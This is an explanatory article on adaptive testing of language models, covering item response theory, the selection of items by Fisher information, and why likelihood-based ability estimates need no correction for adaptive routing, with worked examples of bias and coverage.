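# Adaptive item selection in AI evaluations, and when inference can ignore it

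## How adaptive tests of language models work

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, each with a rule for deciding whether a model has passed. The evaluator usually gives every model the same items and reports the pass rate, the share of items the model passed. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) breaks this procedure into selecting items, scoring each answer and aggregating the scores. To get the pass rate, the evaluator selects every item, scores each answer 0 or 1 and takes the mean. An adaptive test changes the selection step by using a model's earlier answers to choose its next item, so two models taking the same test can get different items.

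The main reason to test adaptively is to save money and computing time. Running one model of about 10 billion parameters through HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks, takes more than $1,700 in fees or 1,200 hours of GPU time, according to figures cited in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Much of that testing reveals very little, because a strong model will pass the easy items and a weak one will fail the hard ones. *Fluid language model benchmarking*, a September 2025 post from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compares the practice to giving elementary school pupils and college students the same exam. Research on cheaper testing has grown quickly since 2024. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on it, of which 21 are mainly about choosing items adaptively and another 15 about deciding when to stop.

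### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test needs an item bank, the full set of items from which it may draw, and some prior knowledge of how hard each item is. It also needs a provisional estimate of the model's ability, written θ, a single number that summarises the model's chance of passing each item. This estimate usually starts at zero, the middle of the scale. ATLAS, the system that Li, Tang and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026), starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to zero. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) instead starts with a few pilot items spread across the range of difficulty and uses the answers to make its first estimate of ability.

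A selection rule then picks the next item. Most rules for language models choose the item that would be most informative if the current ability estimate were correct. ATLAS ranks the remaining items this way and draws one at random from the top five, so that the test does not rely too heavily on one type of item. The model answers, the evaluator scores the answer, and the software recomputes the ability estimate from all the answers so far. In practice, a pass leads to a harder item and a failure to an easier one.

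The loop can end after a fixed number of items, as in the main experiments of Hofmann and colleagues, or once the estimate is precise enough. ATLAS gives each model at least 30 items and at most 500, and stops between those limits when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a threshold. Hofmann and colleagues also tried a precision rule on successive checkpoints of one model in training. It required about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway. When the test ends, the evaluator has a route, meaning the sequence of items that this model received, together with a pass or fail for each.

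### The item response model

"Informative" has no meaning here without a formula that connects ability to the chance of passing. Adaptive tests take theirs from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that grew up around exams for people. The most common version in work on language models is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability θ equals b has a 50% chance of passing. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 pass 18%, 50% and 82% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5 instead, the same models would pass 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so a pass or fail would be much weaker evidence of which model gave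 the answer.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to safety benchmarks. Here a pass is a safe response rather than a correct answer, and a difficult item is one that draws unsafe responses even from fairly safe models.

On a multiple-choice item with four options, a model that knows nothing still passes about a quarter of the time, and the formula above has no room for this: as θ falls, P falls to zero. The three-parameter model adds a floor c, the guessing parameter:

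P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With c = 0.25, the model of ability 0 in the example passes 39% of the time instead of 18%, and a model with θ = b passes 62.5% of the time. Whether the floor is worth adding seems to depend on the benchmark. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks and found that the floor improved the fit on only one, as measured by AIC, a criterion that penalizes each added parameter. Li and colleagues use the floor by default. In their comparison, it clearly helped on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and gave mixed results on four others.

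### Calibration and likelihood

The evaluator estimates a, b and c through calibration, which means collecting many earlier models' answers to every item in the bank and finding the parameters that best fit them. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated on 102 models from a public leaderboard, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues on up to 192, and Li and colleagues on more than 3,000. Calibration also sets the ability scale, which has no natural zero or unit. By convention, the earlier models' abilities are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, so a model with a θ of 2 is well above most of them. To test a new model, the evaluator normally treats the item parameters as known and estimates only θ.

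That estimate comes from the likelihood, the probability of the recorded answers as a function of θ. Suppose a model passes an item of difficulty 0, fails one of difficulty 0.5 and passes one of difficulty 0.1, all with a = 1.5. For any value of θ, the formula gives the probability of each of these three answers, and their product is the likelihood. The product is 0.157 at θ = 0, 0.208 at θ = 1 and 0.086 at θ = 2. The likelihood is highest near θ = 0.67, which is the maximum likelihood estimate of ability.

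Multiplying the three chances together is valid only under local independence, the assumption that, for a model of given ability θ, the answer to one item does not change the chance of passing another. Across models, passes on different items are associated because strong models pass more items. Local independence requires that θ account for all of that association. Two items about the same passage can easily violate it, since a model that misreads the passage is likely to fail both.

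Early in a test, the likelihood alone may not give a finite estimate of ability. After a single pass, for example, it keeps rising as θ grows. Adaptive tests therefore usually combine it with a prior, a bell curve over plausible abilities, and report either the most probable value of θ (as Hofmann and colleagues do) or the average value (as ATLAS does during the test). The prior pulls the estimate towards zero, noticeably after a few answers but hardly at all after many.

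### Why the rule favours even chances

The selection rule measures how useful an item would be by its Fisher information, which for the two-parameter model is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information depends on the slope of its curve and the noise in the answer. The slope, aP(1 − P), is the rate at which the chance of passing, P, changes with ability, θ. An item with a slope near zero cannot separate similar models. The noise is the variance of a pass-or-fail answer, P(1 − P). Information is the slope squared divided by the variance, which gives a²P(1 − P).

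For a given discrimination, this quantity peaks at a²/4, when b = θ and P = 0.5. An item that the model would pass 90% of the time provides 36% as much information, so an evaluator would need about 28 such items to learn as much as from 10 items with P = 0.5. The rule therefore favors items that the model is about as likely to fail as to pass. But the quantity also grows with the square of discrimination, so a highly discriminating item whose difficulty is some way from the model's level can be more informative than a weakly discriminating item right at that level. Guessing also changes which items are most informative. With c = 0.25, the best item is one that the model has about a 68% chance of passing, because some of the passes on harder items are luck.

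The three answers in the likelihood example begin a test of this kind. Suppose every item in the bank has a = 1.5, difficulties come in steps of 0.1, and the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test then runs as follows, where the standard error is one over the square root of the information collected so far.

| Item | Difficulty | Chance of passing at the current estimate | Answer | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
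|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 50% | pass | 0.49 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | fail | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 51% | pass | 0.41 | 0.79 |

The fourth item would have difficulty 0.4. If the model had failed the first item, the second would have had difficulty −0.5, and the test would have followed a different route from there. Each of these items contributes at most 0.56 units of information, so a standard error of 0.3 takes at least 20 items and a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 178. Real banks contain steeper items, which provide more information, and the rule selects them. This is how ATLAS could reach a standard error of 0.1 with an average of 41 items on one benchmark of 5,600.

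### Blocks and branches

Hofmann and colleagues (in Fluid Benchmarking), Li and colleagues (in ATLAS), and Spagliardi and colleagues (on safety benchmarks) all adapt the test after every item. The practical drawback is that the model must finish one item before the software can choose the next.

A multistage test adapts between blocks of items. One example for human test-takers is SELF, a language placement test from Université Grenoble Alpes, described in *Examining the robustness of a model selection procedure* (2024). Every student takes the same first block, which has 36 items in the English version, and the results determine the items in the second. Among tests of language models, the most similar is TailoredBench, by Yuan and colleagues. All models answer the same 10 items. The software finds the earlier models whose answers on those 10 were most similar to the new model's, and uses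 their records on the rest of the benchmark to pick a second block for the new model, for a total of 20 to 40 items. Unlike a classical multistage test, it uses no item response model, and it chooses the second block by similarity to earlier models rather than by level. Ling and colleagues do not count it as adaptive, because nothing changes once the second block has begun. But earlier answers do decide which later items the model sees, which raises the question of whether inference must correct for the selection.

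In a branching test, the follow-up question depends on the model's previous answer and may be written only after that answer. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had one language model interview others. The interviewer gave feedback after errors, then wrote further questions about the model's answer. Models did better on follow-ups to questions they had answered correctly than on follow-ups to questions they had failed, so the overall follow-up score partly reflects first-round performance. Kim and colleagues report the two groups of follow-ups separately and do not intend them for directly comparing accuracy across models.

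Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, often branch too. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a design in which the model answers a question and then faces a rebuttal. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses this design and concentrates on "regressive" sycophancy, a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Such a change is possible only on questions the model first got right, and these differ between models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by challenging models only on 1,000 questions that all of them had first answered correctly. Every model then gets the same follow-up items, but the test leaves out any question that at least one model first got wrong.

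### Two things a score can estimate

An evaluator may want to estimate a model's ability, which is its position on the common scale set by calibration, or its bank accuracy, which is the share of items in the bank it would pass if it took them all. Conventional leaderboards report bank accuracy. This figure depends on the mix of items, so adding a hundred easy ones raises it for every model. Ability does not depend on the mix in that way, but it has meaning only relative to the item response model and the earlier language models used for calibration.

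If the item response model were exactly right, ability and bank accuracy would be nearly interchangeable, because the expected accuracy of a model with ability θ is the average of P(pass) over the bank, which rises whenever θ does. In practice, models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Li and colleagues show two models that both passed 83.3% of the items on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate passed more of the harder items, which were also more discriminating. The gap in ability can be much wider near the top of the range. On one set of adversarial safety prompts, Spagliardi and colleagues found that models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ by almost five units of ability.

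An evaluator can convert an ability estimate back to bank accuracy by keeping the recorded answers for the items that the language model took and using the formula's predictions for the rest. Li and colleagues reconstructed bank accuracy this way with an average error below five percentage points. However, the reconstruction depends on the item response model for every item that the language model didn't take, which in an adaptive test is nearly all of them.

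The raw pass rate on the administered items does not directly estimate either quantity. If items are selected so that the model has an even chance of passing each one, strong and weak models will both tend to have pass rates near one half, even though the strong models answer harder items. Scoring therefore has to account for the difference in difficulty. According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the ability estimate already does this, because it stays on a common scale when different models answer different items. Ling and colleagues are more cautious, warning that adaptively chosen items may no longer represent the full benchmark and that reliable scores depend on a suitable correction.

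Apart from the difficulty of the items, another concern is that the model's own answers, including its lucky passes and unlucky failures, affect which questions it receives next. In the worked example, the second item had difficulty 0.5 only because the model had passed the first. But the likelihood in that example has three factors, one for each answer, and none for the selection rule. This raises the question of whether a score needs correcting for how the test chose its items, or whether the evaluator can compute it as though the items had been fixed in advance.

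## Why the likelihood does not depend on how items were chosen

A score computed from the likelihood usually needs no correction for how the test picked its items. The probability of the full test record, including the item choices, contains a factor for the selection rule. That factor does not depend on ability, so it has no effect on the relative likelihood of different abilities.

### The probability of a whole record

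Suppose the software logs the first item, i₁, and its answer, x₁ (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), then i₂ and x₂, and so on to the last item, iₙ. Let h₁ be the history after one answer, meaning everything in the log so far, h₂ the history after two, and so on. At each step the selection rule picks an item, with a probability that may depend on the history. The model then answers, with a probability that depends on the item and on the model's ability θ. Multiplying these probabilities in order gives the probability of the whole record:

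P(record | θ) = s(i₁) × P(x₁ | i₁, θ) × s(i₂ | h₁) × P(x₂ | i₂, θ) × … × s(iₙ | hₙ₋₁) × P(xₙ | iₙ, θ)

Here s(i₂ | h₁) is the chance that the rule picks item i₂ after the history h₁. Moving all the selection terms to the front leaves

P(record | θ) = C × L(θ)

where C is the product of the selection chances and L(θ) is the product of the answer chances. L(θ) is exactly the likelihood that an evaluator would write down for a fixed test made of the same n items. C can be large or small, but it is the same number whatever θ is.

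This argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the selection rule depends on the model's ability only through the log. Selection software meets this almost by construction, because it chooses items using an estimate of θ calculated from logged answers. The second is that, for a model of given ability facing a given item, the chance of passing does not depend on earlier items and answers. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, base their proofs on this assumption, treating each answer, given the history, as a single pass-or-fail draw with the probability in the item response formula. The assumption is a version of local independence for sequential tests. Giving a language model each item in a fresh context removes one threat to it, which is carryover from earlier items.

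To compare two abilities, an evaluator divides the probability of the record under one by its probability under the other. C appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

P(record | θ = 1) / P(record | θ = 0) = L(1) / L(0)

C also cancels when we use a prior. The posterior, which is the distribution over abilities after seeing the answers, equals the prior times C × L(θ), divided by the total of that quantity over all abilities. Because C is a factor of both the numerator and the denominator, the most probable ability, the average ability and the spread of the posterior are the same as for a fixed test with these items and answers.

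The three answers in the worked example (a pass at difficulty 0, a failure at 0.5, a pass at 0.1) had a likelihood of 0.157 at θ = 0 and 0.208 at θ = 1. Suppose the software had drawn the second and third items at random from the five most informative ones, as ATLAS does. Each draw had a one-in-five chance of producing the item it did, so C is 1/25. The probability of the whole record is then 0.0063 at θ = 0 and 0.0083 at θ = 1. Both figures are smaller by the same factor of 25, so the second is still about 1.3 times the first.

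The result is hard to believe because the route does depend on ability. Strong models end up on hard items, so reaching those items is evidence that a model is strong. But all of this evidence comes from the model's earlier answers, which are already in L(θ). If the selection rule has no randomness, anyone with the code and the list of passes and failures could reconstruct the route exactly. Adding a further term for the route would count the same answers twice.

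### Random choices and stopping rules

If the selection rule is deterministic, as in the table of three items, each s is 1 for the item the rule picked, so C is 1. If the rule involves randomness, C is smaller and nothing else changes. The evaluator can estimate ability this way without knowing C, but does need to know that θ had no separate influence on it.

The same argument covers most of the constraints that test designers add to the basic rule. Chang and Ying list constraints on operational exams such as a set proportion of items from each content area, correct answers spread evenly over options A to D, and limits on how often any one item appears. These make the choice of item depend on the items already used, the composition of the bank or what earlier test-takers received. None uses information about the current test-taker's ability beyond the answers in the log. The argument also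 covers item selection in TailoredBench. Its second block depends on the new model's first 10 answers and on stored records of earlier models, so an evaluator who scored the new model's answers with an item response model could leave the choice of block out of the likelihood.

Stopping works the same way. After each answer, the product gains one more factor, the probability that the test continues (or ends) given the history so far. ATLAS's stopping rule, for example, uses only the number of items given and the standard error. The software computes both from the log, so each stopping factor is 1 or 0 and contains no θ.

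Suppose that all items are equally difficult and equally discriminating, so that a given model has the same chance P of passing each, and that the model passes two items and then fails one. One evaluator had planned to give exactly three items, and another had planned to stop at the first failure. For both, the probability of this record is P²(1 − P), which is highest at P = 2/3, so both should report the same ability. The likelihood of the resulting record is also unaffected if a developer keeps testing until the estimate crosses some target. How estimates from such a rule behave over many repeated tests, including their bias and standard errors, is a separate question.

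### A test with two items

The smallest adaptive test has two items. Let every item have discrimination 1 and the first item have difficulty 0. A model that passes the first item gets a second item of difficulty 2 (the hard route), and a model that fails it gets one of difficulty −2 (the easy route). There are four possible records.

| First item (difficulty 0) | Second item | Probability of this record if θ = 1 | Maximum likelihood ability | Most probable ability with a prior |
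|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | difficulty 2, pass | 20% | no finite value | 1.00 |
| pass | difficulty 2, fail | 53% | 1 | 0.28 |
| fail | difficulty −2, pass | 26% | −1 | −0.28 |
| fail | difficulty −2, fail | 1% | no finite value | −1.00 |

The prior in the last column is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The equation that Chang and Ying give for the maximum likelihood estimate makes the middle rows easy to check. When all discriminations are 1, the estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes on the administered items equals the actual number. On the hard route with one pass, that means

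1 / (1 + exp(−θ)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − 2))) = 1

At θ = 1 the two chances are 73% and 27%, which add up to one expected pass. On the easy route the items have difficulties 0 and −2, and the same reasoning gives θ = −1. Two models with the same 50% pass rate therefore receive ability estimates two units apart, only because their items differ in difficulty. The equation has a term for each answer but none for the routing.

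The probability of taking the hard route is the probability of passing the first item, so multiplying the likelihood by it would count the model's pass at difficulty 0 twice. This would incorrectly raise the estimate for the second row from 1 to about 1.48.

Random routing does not change the estimates here either. Suppose the software randomly sends one in ten of the models that pass the first item to the easy item, and one of those models fails it. Its maximum likelihood ability is −1, the same as for a model that failed the first item and passed the easy one. With equal discriminations, the estimate depends only on which items a model took and how many it passed, and both models took the same two items and passed one. This seems unfair to the model that passed the harder item, but it results from the item response model and would also happen in a fixed test.

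### Unadministered items as missing data

Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data* sets out a general theory for problems of this kind. To apply it to testing, we can imagine that each model has a complete row of answers, one for every item in the bank. The test reveals some of these answers and leaves the others blank. Analysing only the revealed answers, as though the blanks had been planned from the start, is legitimate when two conditions hold.

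Eggen and Verhelst (2011), in *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs*, state that ignoring the process that produced the blanks gives correct direct-likelihood inferences if two conditions hold. The first is that the blanks are missing at random. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, quote Rubin's wording of this condition and restate it formally. It requires that, with the revealed answers fixed, the probability of this particular pattern of blanks is the same whatever the hidden answers are. The second condition is distinctness, which requires that any parameters governing the selection be free to take any of their values whatever the ability θ is, so that knowing them would not narrow down θ.

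The term "direct-likelihood" limits that claim. Seaman and colleagues explain that it means taking the peak of the likelihood as the estimate and using likelihood ratios to decide which other values are plausible. An old convention from the statistician R. A. Fisher keeps every value whose likelihood is more than 1/15 of the peak. For the model that passed at difficulty 0 and failed at difficulty 2, this gives an interval from about −3.3 to 5.3. Two items provide very little information, but the estimate and interval are the same with or without the routing.

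The two-item test meets both conditions. Its items are A (difficulty 0), B (difficulty −2) and C (difficulty 2). *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023) uses a test of this shape, with one item per stage and four possible records, to show how routing restricts the data. The answer to C is blank for every model that failed A. Given a failure on A, the probability of that blank is 1 whether or not the model would have passed C, which is all that missing at random requires. Distinctness holds trivially, because the routing rule is fixed in code and has no parameters to estimate. In a rule like ATLAS's, the only possible selection parameter is the one-in-five chance, which is a software setting and is the same for every model.

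The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the missing answers can differ systematically from the observed ones. Suppose that half of all models have ability −1 and half have ability 1. Among those that pass A, and so go on to C, about 21% will pass C. Among those that fail A, only about 11% would have passed C if they had taken it. An evaluator who treated the observed answers to C as a fair sample would therefore overestimate the pass rate for the whole group. The likelihood avoids this mistake because it includes the answer to A, which accounts for the entire difference.

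The stronger condition, "missing completely at random", requires the blanks to be unrelated to any of the answers. Adaptive tests don't meet it. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, gives a medical example with the same structure, in which a clinic runs a second test only on patients whose first test was positive. If a patient's first result is negative, the second is missing whatever it would have been, so the data are missing at random. But they are not missing completely at random, because the chance that the second result is missing is 1 after a negative first result and 0 after a positive one.

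Seaman and colleagues distinguish two versions of missing at random that many textbooks blur. Rubin's definition applies only to the record that occurred, while the stricter "everywhere" version applies the same condition to every record that could have occurred. An adaptive test whose rule is fixed in advance satisfies the stricter version. The chance that a model gets any particular set of items depends only on its answers to those items, because the rule would have had no other answers to use. This no longer holds if the choices drew on something about the model that the likelihood leaves out.

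### How the result entered testing theory

Psychometricians took up Rubin's framework in the late 1980s, partly to estimate a test-taker's ability when the item parameters are already known, which is the usual position of someone testing a new language model. Mislevy and Wu (1988), in *Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing*, examined why an exam might have blanks, including alternate test forms, adaptive selection, time limits and skipped questions. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, added exams in which candidates choose their own tasks, and asked in each case whether an analyst could ignore the mechanism or had to model it. Van Rijn and colleagues report that Mislevy and Wu proved that the blanks in an adaptive test are missing at random but not completely at random. Adaptive selection is therefore one of the benign mechanisms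 among those that leave most of the data missing. Mislevy (2016) later covered the same ground in *Missing Responses in Item Response Modeling*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Item Response Theory*.

The second purpose was calibration from records in which different people took different items. Cees Glas showed in a 1988 paper, *The Rasch Model and Multistage Testing*, that the analyst can calibrate items from such records by averaging the likelihood over a single ability distribution for the whole population, a method called marginal maximum likelihood. The analyst then does not need a separate distribution for each route, even though the people who reach the hard items are more able than the rest.

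In van Rijn and colleagues' account of his argument, he first writes the probability of a record as the probability of the first answer times the probability of the later answers given the first. The later answers depend on the first only through what it reveals about ability, so he computes their probability using the ability distribution updated by Bayes' rule. Multiplying the two probabilities cancels the updating and leaves a single average over the original population.

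The population with half its models at ability −1 and half at 1 illustrates the cancellation. Half of these models pass A. Models of ability 1 make up 73% of those that pass, up from 50% of the population, so 21% of the passers also pass C. The probability of passing both is therefore 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.105. The direct calculation uses neither the routing nor the updating. The probability of passing both A and C is 0.013 for a model of ability −1 and 0.197 for one of ability 1, and the average of these is also 0.105.

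In *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs*, Eggen and Verhelst extended the treatment to several kinds of incomplete test at once. The justification had appeared almost 20 years earlier, in a 1992 report with the same title from the Dutch testing institute Cito. In their general form of the multistage test, the probability that a person receives a given set of items may be any function of the answers already observed, so the assignment may be partly random. They show that this probability is a separate factor in the likelihood and contains none of the parameters of interest. They treat the item-by-item adaptive test as the limiting case of a multistage test, with stages one item long, so the same proof covers tests that adapt after every item, as Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS do, and tests that adapt between blocks.

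### Does adaptive testing break local independence?

The calculations above multiply the probabilities of separate answers, which requires local independence. Yet the answers in an adaptive test seem to depend on one another, since each one determines which item comes next. Mislevy and Chang (1998) raised this as a paradox in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, which became a journal article in 2000: the usual definition of local independence, written for fixed tests, appears to give the wrong probabilities for patterns of answers in an adaptive test.

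The same problem occurs in the two-item test, even among models that all have ability exactly 1, where differences in ability play no part. The formula gives these models a 73% chance of passing the first item. But all of those that took the items of difficulty 0 and 2 passed the first, because only models that passed it were given the item of difficulty 2. Within this group, the chance of passing the first item and failing the second is 73%, whereas multiplying the two chances from the formula gives 53%.

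Both numbers are correct, but they are different probabilities. The 53% is the chance, before the test starts, that a model of ability 1 will pass the first item, go on to the hard one and fail it. It is the probability of the route and the answers together. The 73% is the chance of those answers given that the model took the hard route. It equals the first number divided by the chance of taking the hard route, which is also 73% for these models (0.534 / 0.731 = 0.731).

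Mislevy and Chang resolve the paradox by adding notation for the selection mechanism, which distinguishes the two quantities. At each step, the formula correctly gives the probability of an answer conditional on the history and the current item. Local independence does not require the answers to be independent conditional on the full sequence of items. Later items are chosen using earlier answers, so they can reveal what those answers were.

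The independence assumption is easy to misstate. Wang, Fellouris and Chang (2015), in *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision*, assume that the joint probability of the answers, given all the selected items, is the product of their separate probabilities. They then remark that the answers are "far from independent" because each item depends on earlier answers. Read literally, their assumption fails in the two-item test, where the list of items reveals the first answer. The step-by-step version in Chang and Ying, which conditions only on the past, holds in that test.

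With longer blocks, conditioning on the route also creates dependence inside the first block. Suppose the first block has three items of difficulty 0 and the models have ability 0, so each model passes each item with probability 1/2. Two or more passes lead to a hard block. Before routing, the three answers are independent. But among models routed to the hard block, those that failed the first item must have passed the other two to get there.

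Some statistical methods condition on the route, often without the analyst noticing, and this can drastically change the ability estimate. In the two-item test, dividing the likelihood of a pass and then a failure by the probability of the hard route removes the first answer. The likelihood of the remaining answer, a failure at difficulty 2, keeps rising as ability falls, so the estimate drops from 1 to minus infinity.

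A less obvious version of the same error occurs in calibration. Conditional maximum likelihood, a popular way to estimate item difficulties, removes ability from the calculation by comparing only people with the same total score. Total scores are comparable only among people who took the same items, so the method has to treat each route through the test separately. Eggen and Verhelst simulated answers to a test with a three-item first block, an easier second block for those who passed at most one item and a harder second block for the rest. They ran the method on the data as though the routes had been fixed in advance. It placed an easy item with a true difficulty of −1.25 at −1.71, and a hard item with a true difficulty of 1.25 at 1.67. When everyone took every item, it gave −1.28 and 1.26.

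Everyone on the easy route was sent there because they did badly on the first block. This makes the first block look harder than it is, and the items in the easy block look easier by comparison. The reverse happens on the hard route. Eggen and Verhelst largely removed the error by leaving the first-block items out of the estimation, which brought the two difficulties to −1.33 and 1.29. Marginal maximum likelihood does not need this correction because it does not condition on the route.

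Tests of local independence can also mislead if they ignore how items were selected. A common check counts how often people pass both items of a pair and compares this with the number that the item response model predicts. van Rijn and colleagues show that when one item comes before a routing decision and the other after it, the usual prediction is wrong even if the model is correct, because only people with certain first-block scores take both. They derive predictions that account for the routing, and in their simulations the corrected check had a satisfactory false-alarm rate. An evaluator who ran the uncorrected check on the logs of an adaptive test could mistake an effect of routing for a violation of local independence.

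## What ignoring the selection does not guarantee

An evaluator can have the right likelihood and still get estimates that are wrong on average, with error bars that are too short. Bias and coverage are defined over repetitions of the test. Suppose the same model took the same test thousands of times, with its answers varying by chance. The estimate is unbiased if its average over those runs equals the true ability, and a 95% interval has correct coverage if it contains the true ability in 95% of them. Seaman and colleagues point out that direct-likelihood and Bayesian inference use only the record that occurred. Bias, standard errors and confidence intervals are meaningful only when we also consider the records that could have occurred.

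The two evaluators with different stopping plans both saw two passes and then a failure, and both estimated the chance of passing at 2/3. If a model whose true chance is 0.5 took each test many times, the estimates would average 0.50 on the three-item test but only 0.31 on the test that stops at the first failure. Half of the runs on the second test would end after one item, with an estimate of 0, and a quarter would end after two items, with an estimate of 1/2, and so on. The likelihood is right for every record in both tests, but the stopping rule changes how often each record occurs.

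The bias from stopping can also be small. In *Likelihood Based Frequentist Inference When Data Are Missing at Random*, Kenward and Molenberghs (1998) simulated a study that takes 100 measurements with true mean 0 and standard deviation 1, stops if their total is negative, and otherwise takes 100 more. Across 5,000 runs, the sample means averaged −0.02, a fifth of the standard error of a mean of 100 measurements. The average fell below 0 because only the runs that started high took more data, which tended to pull their means back toward 0. A developer who stops testing once a score looks good enough would get an upward bias.

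### Rubin's stronger condition

For inference based on repeated sampling, Rubin required both that the blanks be missing at random and that the recorded data be "observed at random". The second requirement means that the actual pattern of blanks would have been equally likely whatever the recorded answers had been. Together, the two requirements amount to a form of missing completely at random, which adaptive tests do not meet.

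Rubin's result also concerns repetitions with the same pattern of blanks, which in an adaptive test means the same route. In the two-item test with the bell-curve prior, models of ability 1 get an average estimate of 0.47 on the hard route and −0.31 on the easy one. If an evaluator had fixed the hard route's two items in advance, the average would have been 0.27. An evaluator who treats the route as a fixed design therefore uses the wrong sampling distribution, even though the estimate for each record is correct.

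Some repeated-sampling results still hold when the selection is ignored. Seaman and colleagues show that if the data are missing at random for every record that could have occurred, and the selection parameters are distinct from ability, then the maximum likelihood estimate, likelihood intervals and likelihood-ratio tests are the same in each of those records whether or not the selection is modelled. *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) likewise argues for weakening Rubin's conditions for maximum likelihood, provided that the measure of precision comes from the recorded data. But if the estimator is biased when the selection is modelled, it has the same bias when the selection is ignored. Eggen and Verhelst caution that missing at random and distinctness do not by themselves guarantee consistency (convergence on the true value as data accumulate) or approximately normal errors.

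### The two-item test, outcome by outcome

The two-item test is small enough to work out its bias exactly. Take a model of ability 1. Maximum likelihood has no average here, because in 21% of runs the model passes both items or fails both, and the estimate is infinite. With the prior, the four possible estimates are 1.00, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.00. Weighting each by its probability gives

0.197 × 1.00 + 0.534 × 0.28 + 0.256 × (−0.28) + 0.013 × (−1.00) ≈ 0.26

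On average the estimate is 0.74 too low. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from combining a prior centred on 0 with only two answers, which gives even a model that passes both items on the hard route an estimate of just 1.00. The routing adds little, since a fixed test of two items of difficulty 0 gives an average estimate of 0.31, only 0.05 higher. That difference comes from the large jump to difficulty 2 or −2, not from adapting as such. After one answer the most probable ability is 0.4 or −0.4, so the usual selection rule would choose a second item of that difficulty, and the average estimate would again be 0.31.

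Coverage is just as erratic. The table's intervals extend 1.96 posterior standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error is 1/√(I + 1), where I is the test information and the 1 is the prior's contribution.

| Test | Average estimate, ability 1 | Coverage, ability 1 | Coverage, ability 2 | Coverage, ability 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, second item at 2 or −2 | 0.26 | 99% | 44% | 58% |
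| Adaptive, second item at 0.4 or −0.4 | 0.31 | 95% | 73% | 0% |
| Fixed, both items at 0 | 0.31 | 93% | 78% | 0% |

An exact 95% Bayesian interval covers the true ability 95% of the time on average over abilities drawn from the prior. Coverage can be much lower for a model in the tail of the prior, where the strongest new models often are. The fixed test has this problem as badly as the adaptive ones.

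### Why longer tests do better

The reason that adaptive tests improve with length lies in the score function, the slope of the log-likelihood. For the two-parameter model it is

S(θ) = a₁(x₁ − P₁(θ)) + a₂(x₂ − P₂(θ)) + … + aₙ(xₙ − Pₙ(θ))

where xₖ is the answer to the kth item and Pₖ(θ) is the chance of passing it. At the true ability, every term has an expected value of zero given the history so far, because the rule settles on the item before the model answers it. A running total with this property is a martingale. It behaves like the winnings of a gambler in a fair game, who may use all past results to choose the next stake but cannot make the average gain anything other than zero.

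This holds even in the two-item test. For a model of ability 1, the four outcomes have scores of 1, 0, −0.68 and −1.68, and weighting these by their probabilities gives exactly zero. The estimate is biased anyway because it is a curved function of the score. With more information, the estimate stays within a short, nearly straight stretch of that curve, and its error is approximately

θ̂ − θ ≈ S(θ) / I(θ)

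where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate and I(θ) is the total information. The typical size of S(θ) grows only as the square root of the information, so the error shrinks as more information accumulates. The prior contributes a fixed amount, so its influence fades too.

Chang and Ying prove versions of this. Their simplest case is the Rasch model, in which every item has a discrimination of 1. If the test always gives an item whose difficulty equals the current maximum likelihood estimate, the estimate converges on the true ability and its error is approximately normal, with a standard error of 2/√n after n items. This is as precise as a test designed with the model's ability known in advance. If the test has to choose from a limited set of difficulties, the estimate still converges and its error is still approximately normal, but the standard error depends on the information actually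 collected.

The two-parameter model needs more conditions. Discriminations must stay between two fixed positive bounds. For the normal approximation, the sum of their squares must also grow at a rate that does not vary by chance from one run to another. Chang and Ying give examples of what happens without the bounds. If discriminations shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total information never reaches 0.42, so the standard error stays above 1.5 however long the test is. If they grow as 1, 8, 27 and so on, each new answer moves the estimate less and less. After a series of unlucky early failures, the estimate can settle more than one unit below the true ability even if the AI model passes every later item.

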